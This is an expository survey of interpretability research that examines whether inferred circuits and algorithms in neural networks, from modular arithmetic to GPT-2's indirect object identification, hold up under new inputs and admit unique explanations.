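In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) inferred a model's algorithm mainly from which questions it answered correctly, then looked inside the model for the steps. Each prompt contains examples of a function $z = ax + by$ modulo 29, so $z$ is the remainder when $ax + by$ is divided by 29. The model has to predict $z$ for a new pair $(x, y)$ without being told the coefficients $a$ and $b$. There are 841 (29 × 29) possible pairs of coefficients, and the out-of-distribution test uses pairs that were absent from training.

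Six-layer models could solve new functions when trained on about 256 or more functions. At exactly 256, the ability appeared but faded with further training, so a test at the end would have missed it. With more functions, the ability lasted. He et al. attribute the fading to competition between a circuit that memorises functions and one that works them out from the prompt. They infer this from the shape of the loss curves, which does not show the circuits directly. Shallower models, which have less capacity to memorise, did not lose the ability in this way. The thresholds depend on a carefully balanced training procedure, without which the models did not learn any of the functions.

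The proposed algorithms for new functions are *ratio matching* and *modular regression*. Ratio matching finds an example whose inputs are a multiple of the new inputs and scales its answer by the same factor. If $(1, 2)$ gives 18, then $(2, 4)$ must give 36, which is 7 modulo 29. Modular regression can also add examples together. If $(1, 2)$ gives 18 and $(0, 1)$ gives 6, then $(1, 3)$ must give 18 + 6, or 24. The table shows how many of the 841 possible inputs each algorithm can solve if every example has a different ratio of $y$ to $x$.

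| Examples in the prompt | Ratio matching | Modular regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 (3%) | 29 (3%) |
| 2 | 57 (7%) | 841 (100%) |
| 10 | 281 (33%) | 841 (100%) |

With one example, models with two and four layers answered correctly on the inputs that ratio matching can solve. This is evidence against the explanation that the models match the prompt to a memorised function, since their successes on a new function would then not depend on the ratio. It does not distinguish ratio matching from modular regression, because the two algorithms are identical when there is only one example and so nothing to add.

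With about ten examples, the four-layer model was right on nearly every input, while the two-layer model still relied mostly on matching ratios. With 31 random examples, ratio matching can solve about 65 per cent of inputs, so a model that never learned to combine examples could still score high enough to seem to generalise fairly well.

The internal evidence is most useful when the prompt has two examples, where the algorithms first differ. In the four-layer model, the last layer's vectors were then nearly identical for all inputs except those whose ratio matched one of the examples, as expected from ratio matching. With more examples, inputs with the same correct answer had similar vectors, as expected from modular regression. He and colleagues conclude that the model switches from ratio matching to modular regression as the prompt grows. Like Akyürek and colleagues' probes, these similarities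 do not show whether the model uses the information in the vectors. Researchers also disagree about which algorithm models use even for plain modular addition.

### A visual illusion for a language model

The clearest case of a prediction made before the test is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's large language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. In the paper's main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "aluminum", which needs nine more characters, including the space, the model should predict a line break. If the next word is "tin", which needs four, the model should continue the line.

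The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the length of a line in characters. Several heads in the first layers each attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spread their attention over more recent tokens. Their combined output estimates the character count from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, with a correction for long and short tokens. Later heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the internal vectors that encodes the count with the average for a different count, the model's line break predictions changed.

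Gurnee and colleagues then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In listings of code changes, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended instead to "@@", a marker after which it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, so they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to the marker as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

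To check whether any strange insertion would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few pairs disrupted the prediction strongly, and most of these were also associated with code or used as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

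This control rules out a general sensitivity to odd characters, but not every other explanation. Code symbols might also lead the model to treat the text as no longer having a fixed width, which would make a line break less likely even if the count were correct. This could produce the same correlation, because code symbols would both attract the heads and change the apparent type of text. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by leaving "@@" in the prompt and restoring the original attention pattern in the counting heads. If the line break returned, the miscount would be the cause.

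A second experiment also supports the miscount explanation. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one could change the answer, regardless of the order of the choices. But if the text after the marker was longer than the other choice, the model picked the other choice as shorter. We would expect this if the model restarted its count at "@@". Uncertainty about the type of text would not explain why the length after the marker matters.

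Building the illusion required knowing which tokens the heads attend to, but not exactly how the model represents the count. Descriptions of that representation can be less useful for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that, for lines of up to 150 characters, the internal vectors for different counts lie along a curve that resembles a helix. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a helix accounts for 69 per cent of the variance in a base model's vectors for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent when the range extends to 300. A better fit also did not guarantee better line breaks. Fine-tuning on the task itself gave a fit of 73 per cent on the shorter range and an average error of 4.6 characters, while fine-tuning the vectors towards an ideal helix gave a fit of 93 per cent and an average error of 7.3 characters.

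## Whether one model admits several explanations

A successful prediction supports an inferred algorithm only against the alternatives that researchers considered, and several algorithms may meet the usual standards for a good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation *identifiable* if only one algorithm meets the chosen standard. Having several possible explanations for one model is easy to confuse with a simpler problem, in which different models use different algorithms to follow the same rule. In that case, the right test can show which algorithm each model uses.

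### Bracket models with dissimilar attention

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that read nested brackets of several types, such as "([])", and predict the next bracket. To close a bracket correctly, a model must know the type of the last bracket still open. Earlier researchers had found heads that attend to exactly that bracket, but Wen and colleagues proved that a model doesn't need such a head.

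Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Under mild technical conditions, such a model can predict optimally at every length only if matched pairs cancel in the second layer:

$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, v_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, v_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here $s$ is the attention score that a bracket receives from the current position, and $v$ is its value vector after normalisation subtracts the mean. The proof repeatedly inserts the same matched pair into a string. If each copy left a remainder, the remainders would eventually outweigh the information about which bracket is still open.

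Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, including one that spreads attention evenly over the whole string. With even attention, the values of the two square brackets in "( [ ] (" are exact opposites, so only the two round brackets remain in the sum. The MLP can identify the deeper one and determine that the next closing bracket must be round. The theorem still requires the difference between the scores of two matched brackets to stay the same whichever closing bracket is at the current position. A second theorem extends the result to nearly optimal models, but its definition of "nearly" is very strict. With two bracket types and equal chances of opening and closing, the permitted loss shrinks by a factor of 16 with each extra token.

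In experiments, ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted at least 97 per cent of closing brackets correctly in distribution, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket. The researchers compared 40 random initialisations on one string by summing the squared differences between attention weights. The average was 2.20 for models with position encoding and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer as the theorem assumes, however, the average fell to 0.24 for one choice of encoding. The theorem permits a wide range of patterns in that setting, but models trained from different seeds had similar ones. Changing the encoding or the learning rate affected the patterns more than changing the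 seed did.

A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to a model's output. A one-layer model that copied bracket strings with over 90 per cent accuracy had a head that seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which does not help with copying. The model can bypass this head because the residual stream already contains each token it must output. Single weight matrices are no more reliable as evidence. Wen and colleagues prove that one large random transformer can be pruned in two ways to closely approximate two unrelated models, and that the two pruned versions can share any chosen weight matrix. They add that these results do not contradict work that traces a whole circuit.

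Attention patterns helped Li and colleagues predict which bracket models would follow the nesting rule. But how completely matched pairs cancel depends on scores and values together, so it can't be determined from an attention map alone. Wen and colleagues' models did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets when their matched pairs cancelled less completely. A training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy, but it also exposed the models to slightly longer strings, which may explain part of the gain.

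### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two algorithms in models that add numbers modulo 59. Many such models place the numbers around a circle, with number $t$ at angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. A model usually has several circles, each with a different $k$.

The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, as in $\cos(wa+wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$, and attention can supply it. The *pizza* algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points instead. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the line identifies the sum. For each possible answer $c$, the algorithms produce the scores

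$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for $k=1$ the extra factor in the pizza score is only 0.027 when the numbers are 29 apart.

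Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with attention fixed at a constant and one with ordinary attention. Both answered perfectly when intact.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to changes in either input | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

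The pizza algorithm treats its two inputs symmetrically, so small changes to either should affect the score in the same way. The clock algorithm generally lacks this symmetry. *Distance irrelevance* is low when the distance between $a$ and $b$ explains most of the variation in the right answer's score. All three rows therefore suggest a pizza in the left column and a clock in the right. With only one circle left, the constant-attention model's accuracy was 32.8 per cent overall and zero at certain distances. The pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the model's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

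These tests worked because each algorithm implied specific values for quantities other than the answer. The tests don't cover every model. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments had circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of models with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues leave the others mostly unexplained and suggest that some models mix the two algorithms.

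McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. In both, each circle gives the right answer the highest score and its neighbours on that circle slightly lower scores. The right answer has different neighbours on different circles, so only the right answer gets the highest score on all of them. With only the $k=1$ circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994. Adding a circle with $k=17$ raises these scores to 2 and 1.73. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the numbers they counted in trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs fit this pattern. They call the algorithm the *approximate Chinese remainder theorem*, after the theorem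 that a number can be identified from its remainders.

The two accounts are compatible because Zhong and colleagues tested how a model combines two numbers within a circle, while the theory of McCracken and colleagues describes how it combines circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes an even more general description, in which all these models compute the same map from pairs of angles to a single angle through different intermediate steps. This description nearly restates the rule, since any correct model with circular inputs and outputs has to approximate that map.

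### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute about how networks multiply permutations is less settled. A permutation rearranges a list, and multiplying two of them means applying one after the other. According to McCracken and colleagues, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks represent each permutation as a matrix and combine the matrices, much as the clock combines angles. Stander et al. then reverse-engineered networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on *cosets* instead. A coset here is a set of permutations with something in common, such as all those that move the first item to third place. A network that identifies several cosets containing the answer can find it where they overlap.

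Similar networks could support both explanations partly because matrix entries can encode cosets. In the simplest matrix for a permutation, the entry in row 3 and column 1 is 1 exactly when the permutation moves the first item to third place. Weights that track this entry therefore fit either explanation. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to show how the network combines the entries, for example whether its hidden units contain the terms of a matrix product.

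McCracken and colleagues think the coset finding refutes the claim that all such networks combine matrices. They also say it agrees with their own theory, because approximate cosets are a looser version of cosets. But they prove their theory only for modular addition and conjecture that it extends to other groups, and describing the networks in the same terms doesn't show that they take the same steps.

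### Two gate sequences in one network

Two explanations of a single network can both pass every test that researchers normally apply. For example, an invented network might compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs, A and B, is 1. Its first layer has units for OR, for NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and for a copy of A. From these, one second-layer unit computes whether only A is 1, and another computes whether only B is 1. The network outputs 1 if either of those two units is 1.

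| A, B | OR | NAND | Copy of A | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One explanation of how a network computes A XOR B is that it computes OR and NAND, then outputs 1 if both are 1. Another is that it computes "only A" and "only B", then outputs 1 if either is 1. Activation patching can test each explanation. Setting the OR unit to 1 during a run on 0, 0 switches on the "only B" unit and changes the output to 1, as the first explanation predicts. Setting the "only A" unit to 1 in the same run also changes the output to 1, as the second predicts. Both explanations pass this test for every pair of inputs and every unit in them, and both use three gates, so simplicity doesn't favour either.

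Both explanations are also true, because the network computes one pair of gates in its first layer and the other pair in its second. Calling either one *the* algorithm would be a mistake. The test does not rule out this mistake because it checks only the units an explanation refers to.

### Exhaustive searches

Méloux and colleagues looked for such ambiguity in trained MLPs small enough to search almost completely. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The *circuit-first* strategy finds a part of the network that reproduces the full network's outputs, then looks for gates that match the activity of that part's neurons. The *algorithm-first* strategy starts with a sequence of gates and looks for neurons that can act as each gate. An explanation passes if patching those neurons always changes the output as the sequence predicts.

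One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. The circuit-first search found 85 error-free circuits and an average of 536 ways to read each one as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 readings. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two sequences of gates. Both passed, and the search found 159 ways to locate them in the network.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished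 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their outputs.

These counts overstate how many different algorithms the networks could be using. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list every sequence that passed the algorithm-first test, 4 out of 56 candidates. Two of them are

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big)$$

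where ¬ means "not", ∧ "and" and ∨ "or". They use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped, so they are one algorithm in two notations. The remaining two form a similar pair, which adds a redundant check. What relabelling can't explain is that the network had two different neurons that could each play the part of OR.

Many of the circuit-first readings differ only on combinations of values that no input produces. In the same network, one neuron can represent whether A and B are equal and another can represent NAND. The output neuron can then be read as computing either "not equal" or "not equal, and NAND". These readings disagree only if A and B differ while NAND is 0, which no input can produce because NAND is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Patching could create this combination and show which reading is right, but the circuit-first standard doesn't require this test.

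XOR is also an easy test to pass, because a circuit has to match only four answers, and there are only 16 possible sets of four. A task with more inputs would rule out more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models must show why.

### Interventions that create their own effect

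Patching can also support a wrong explanation of how the model normally works. According to Méloux and colleagues, Makelov et al. (2023) warned that an intervention can activate a *dormant pathway*, which has no part in the model's usual computation. This is a particular risk when an experimenter patches a direction that combines several neurons.

Suppose the value of neuron $x$ differs by 1 between singular and plural sentences, but nothing later in the network uses it. The output depends on neuron $y$, which is 0 on all the test sentences. Patching either neuron from a plural sentence into a singular one changes nothing. But if the experimenter patches only the diagonal direction between them, the difference of 1 in $x$ becomes a change of 0.5 in both neurons. The change in $y$ affects the output, so the diagonal appears to carry the plural.

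The warning concerned distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradient descent to find directions that behave like a given variable. Wu et al. (2024) replied, among other points, that the method's explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state what an explanation is for. That seems too generous, because prediction is always relative to some set of inputs, and the diagonal works as an explanation only while $y$ stays at 0.

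The choice of map causes a further problem. In *causal abstraction*, the theory behind the algorithm-first strategy, an algorithm describes a network if some map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables and interventions have matching effects on both. Sutter et al. (2025) examine what happens when this map can be any nonlinear function. A layer that just copies A and B gives such a map enough information to calculate OR and NAND, so an explanation could credit the layer with gates that only the map computes. To pass patching tests, the map must also assign network states to combinations of OR and NAND values that no input produces, but neurons with continuous values have plenty of unused states for this.

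### Narrowing the choice

The most direct remedy is to limit the maps. Researchers can require each variable to correspond to a neuron or to a direction in the network's internal vectors. This excludes maps that perform the network's computation themselves, but it assumes that the network stores variables in this way. A search limited to single directions would miss a number represented as a position on a circle, which takes two directions. Limits also don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues assigned gates only to simple ranges of neuron activity and still found many explanations.

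Preferring the smallest explanation would remove redundant checks, but Méloux and colleagues found that it could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover the parts of the network it would otherwise leave out. Full causal abstraction requires an account of all the network's internal states, while the usual patching score does not. In the invented XOR network, the OR–NAND explanation would then have to include what the "only A" and "only B" units do, and the two partial explanations would become parts of a complete one. This standard is hard to apply because it requires knowledge of the whole network. Vilas and colleagues offer a looser alternative, which is to trust an explanation more when it passes several different kinds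 of test.

We can also accept more than one explanation. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which start from different quantities and predict the same motions. The Clock and approximate remainder theorem explanations can likewise both be true of one model because they describe it at different levels. But we can't accept both explanations when they contradict each other at the same level, such as two conflicting claims about which neuron carries OR.

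### When the ambiguity affects predictions

Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 questions. If the clock and pizza algorithms both answer all of them correctly, knowing which one a model uses cannot change a prediction about its OOD accuracy. The difference matters if someone changes the model. Pruning all but one circle would make the pizza algorithm fail on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on that circle, while the clock algorithm's accuracy would not depend on how far apart the numbers are.

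The gate explanations agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but the networks of Méloux and colleagues also accept other numbers. None of the explanations predicts the output for an input of 0.5, so a researcher who expects such inputs needs the actual weights.

The main concern is explanations that agree on the tested inputs but differ on others. In the copying model that Kawata and colleagues trained with a single gap length, a circuit with only the positional link and one with only the trigger-matching component would both pass a test on the training data. A researcher who has both explanations can move the first trigger and check which one matches the model's output.

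The problem is harder when nobody has listed the alternative explanations, and listing them is infeasible for any large model if five neurons per layer already allow 910,000. An untested explanation may then predict a failure that the accepted one doesn't. The explanation based on the diagonal direction would be right about every test sentence but could be wrong about the first sentence that activated $y$.

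## Whether explanations hold on inputs they were not built from

Researchers can test an explanation by running it in place of the model on new inputs. If the explanation is a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and count how often its answers match the full model's on the same inputs. High agreement on the inputs used to build the explanation doesn't guarantee high agreement on others, because several explanations can fit one model and ablating a head can have different effects in and out of distribution.

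Researchers who rely on a substitute can underestimate how well the model generalises, because the substitute can fail on inputs the model handles correctly. They can also miss the model's failures on inputs where the substitute succeeds.

### Brackets in fewer dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found both problems in two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets. The strings had 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, and the models had to choose a closing bracket whose partner was at least ten positions back. The trained models resembled a known hand-written algorithm in which the first layer works out the nesting depth at each position and the second uses the depth to find the last bracket still open.

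Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. The first used *singular value decomposition*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the first few of 32 directions. The second grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each key or query with the centre of its cluster. The third, *one-hot attention*, kept the original keys and queries but gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

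Four directions were enough for almost 100 per cent agreement with the original model on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the version with fewer directions and the clustered version disagreed with it much more often. The keys and queries in these two versions still distinguished odd depths from even ones, but had lost some of the detail that separates one even depth from another.

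This comparison is between familiar and new patterns, which is not quite the same as between inputs in and out of distribution. Long patterns almost never recur, so the strings with familiar patterns had at most 30 tokens. A fresh string from the training distribution nearly always has a new pattern, and Friedman and colleagues report nearly identical results on these fresh strings and on long strings with new patterns. The near-perfect agreement therefore came from an unusually easy sample, and the simplified versions were already less accurate on typical strings from the training distribution.

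Strings nested more than ten levels deep are a real distribution shift, and the original model was right on about 75 per cent of them. A version that kept only eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, on strings that the original got right. The directions came from strings with at most ten levels, so the method probably discarded directions that the model uses mainly for greater depths.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely on every other test but was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeper strings. On those strings, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but still answered wrongly, apparently because other brackets received too much attention. One-hot attention puts all the attention on the highest-scoring bracket, so the others receive none. Summarising the head as "attends to the last open bracket"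 would miss the same errors.

### A simplified induction head

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified the keys and queries of one head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly, so every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified model. Agreement was lower in the new languages than in Java. The drop was larger for closing brackets and words already used in the function than for spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from the nearest characters.

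One head, whose attention patterns resemble those of an induction head, stood out. When it was reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the new languages. The real head therefore copied more reliably in unfamiliar languages than one would infer from its simplified version.

Agreement did not fall noticeably on Java functions with deeper nesting, or on a separate task in which a model had to use a familiar verb in new combinations. All these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger discrepancies.

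### Right answers where the model is wrong

A circuit can also reproduce a model's right answers but not its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on *indirect object identification*. In this task, a language model reads a prompt such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" and should prefer "Sara" to "Courtney" as the next word. In 2023, Kevin Wang and others published the best-known circuit for the task, 26 attention heads that they identified by hand in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer the last heads away from it, and the last heads copy the other name.

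Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts that the full model gets right, $A_{\text{ok}}$, and on prompts that it gets wrong, $A_{\text{err}}$. If the model errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts, overall agreement is

$$A = (1-\varepsilon)\,A_{\text{ok}} + \varepsilon\,A_{\text{err}}$$

GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.00884. The table shows the results under mean ablation, which replaces the output of each component outside the circuit with its average output over other prompts. Of the three automated methods for choosing connections, ACDC removes them one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them using gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which to keep. The last row is a hypothetical circuit that always picks the right name, and the last column applies the formula. All figures in the table are percentages.

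| Circuit | $A_{\text{ok}}$ | $A_{\text{err}}$ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads found by hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 98.8 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 96.5 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 98.6 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 97.5 |
| Always right (invented) | 100 | 0 | 99.1 |

The invented circuit has the highest overall agreement, although it reproduces none of the model's errors. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces almost three times as many errors as the 26 heads, but its overall agreement is slightly lower. The model makes so few errors that reproducing all of them instead of none would raise overall agreement by only 0.88 percentage points. The usual faithfulness score also obscures the problem, because it compares the circuit's average preference for the right name with the full model's. The 26 heads score 0.956 out of a nominal 1.

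Error agreement is also easy to misinterpret because this task has only two possible answers, so any change that makes a circuit choose the wrong name more often will reproduce more of the model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with ones from a single other prompt instead of an average, the error agreement of the 26 heads rose to 40.6 per cent, but their agreement on right answers fell to 91.2 per cent.

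The model's errors in these tests are in-distribution, since all the prompts come from the same templates. They matter for OOD prediction because they occur on inputs where the model's rule and the intended rule give different answers. A circuit that returns the intended answer on most of these inputs describes the intended rule better than it describes the model.

### Close calls and rare errors

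Narrow margins explain little of the circuits' failure to reproduce the model's errors. A model's errors tend to have narrow margins, and when GPT-2 small scores the wrong name only just above the right one, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had a similar margin. The 26 heads still matched the model on 94.9 per cent of the paired right answers but only 14.8 per cent of the errors.

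Circuits explain much more in some other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. It matched only 46.7 per cent of the right answers whose margins were similar to those of the errors.

Another possible cause is that few of the examples used to find circuits are errors. Giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC raised its circuit's agreement with the model's errors on the name task from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, though it lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. But the rarity of errors cannot be the only cause. When Gemma 2 2B answered the science questions, 38 per cent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the connections agreed with 80.3 per cent of right answers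 and 54.4 per cent of errors.

One circuit reproduced a model's errors slightly better than its right answers. The four-layer model completes the documentation of Python functions by choosing the next argument name from 14 candidates, and it is wrong on 35 per cent of these prompts. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 per cent of the model's errors and 65.6 per cent of its right answers. With 14 candidates, a circuit would rarely choose the same wrong name by chance, so this one probably contains much of what causes the errors. But its answers differ from the model's on about a third of all prompts, so it is not an accurate substitute for the model.

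### The missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads missing from the 26-head circuit. They made 63 additions, each restoring one head's output at one kind of position in the prompt. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on the 225 prompts that the model got wrong, and fell from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent on the rest. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, so overall agreement rose by only 0.12 percentage points.

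Two controls make it unlikely that the larger circuit simply chose the wrong name more often. Random additions with a similar structure gave error agreement between 17.3 and 41.3 per cent. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name until it lost as many right answers as the larger circuit gave error agreement of 20.4 per cent.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read if the object had been "snack", and this restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Varying the object would be a good test of the full model because the object has no bearing on who receives it, but nothing in the 26-head circuit would lead a researcher to try this.

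### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Ablation changes the inputs to a circuit's remaining components. A head that normally reads activations from the current prompt now also reads averages, zeros or activations from another prompt, and this combination may never occur when the full model runs. Testing a circuit by ablation therefore exposes its components to a distribution shift.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether this shift can give the worse of two circuits the better faithfulness score. They compared circuits of equal size on four language tasks. The score measured how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. On separate prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model or, in one task about comparing years, a valid answer.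 When ablated activations were replaced with values from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on this count got the better score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on which of four automated methods had found the circuits. Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit about half the time.

The wrong choices were worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. Each count used only 100 prompts, so a single prompt changes the result by a full point, and some of the reversals may be sampling noise. Noise is a much weaker explanation for the results under zero ablation. When Geng and colleagues made variants of a published circuit for comparing years, the worse variant got the better score in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and it was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

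To test whether the altered inputs caused the wrong choices, they took 100 pairs that the score had misranked on two sets of prompts. They restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits without changing the circuits. This corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts for 96 pairs. The result supports their explanation, but the search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which gave it many chances to succeed. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily restored signals can reverse a ranking in either direction.

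The standard for the better circuit is an average over all prompts. GPT-2 small makes about one error per 100 prompts on the name task, so a circuit could count as better without reproducing any of the model's errors.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

A circuit can also merge mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed this with a dataset that mixed addition and *entity binding*, a task in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits with 5 per cent of the connections in Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every connection ablated.

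| Examples used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding do not work on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its connections, 28 per cent occur in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore does not show that the model handles all its examples in the same way.

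A circuit found on one variant of a task can also fail on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and found a separate circuit for each variant. They then tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and 0.27 when the question asked for the eighth.

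A one-way result does not prove that the mechanisms differ, because one circuit may contain the other plus extra parts for harder prompts. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are better evidence of a difference. Results were most consistent on the task closest to induction, continuing a repeated sequence. All nine pairs worked in both directions, though they involved only three variants in each model.

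As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group examples by which connections matter for each one, then find a circuit for each group. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, and in four of them, different circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split. Anyone predicting behaviour on new inputs must also first decide which group's circuit applies, a question Rai and colleagues leave open.

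### Guarantees about the dataset

A circuit that changes when researchers replace a few examples probably reflects those examples more than the model. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against this. They run an existing method many times, each time deleting every example with probability $p$. They keep a component if the method includes it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, reject it if the method excludes it equally often, and otherwise make no decision. With high confidence, the decisions to keep or reject components then stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or replacements in the dataset, where

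$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

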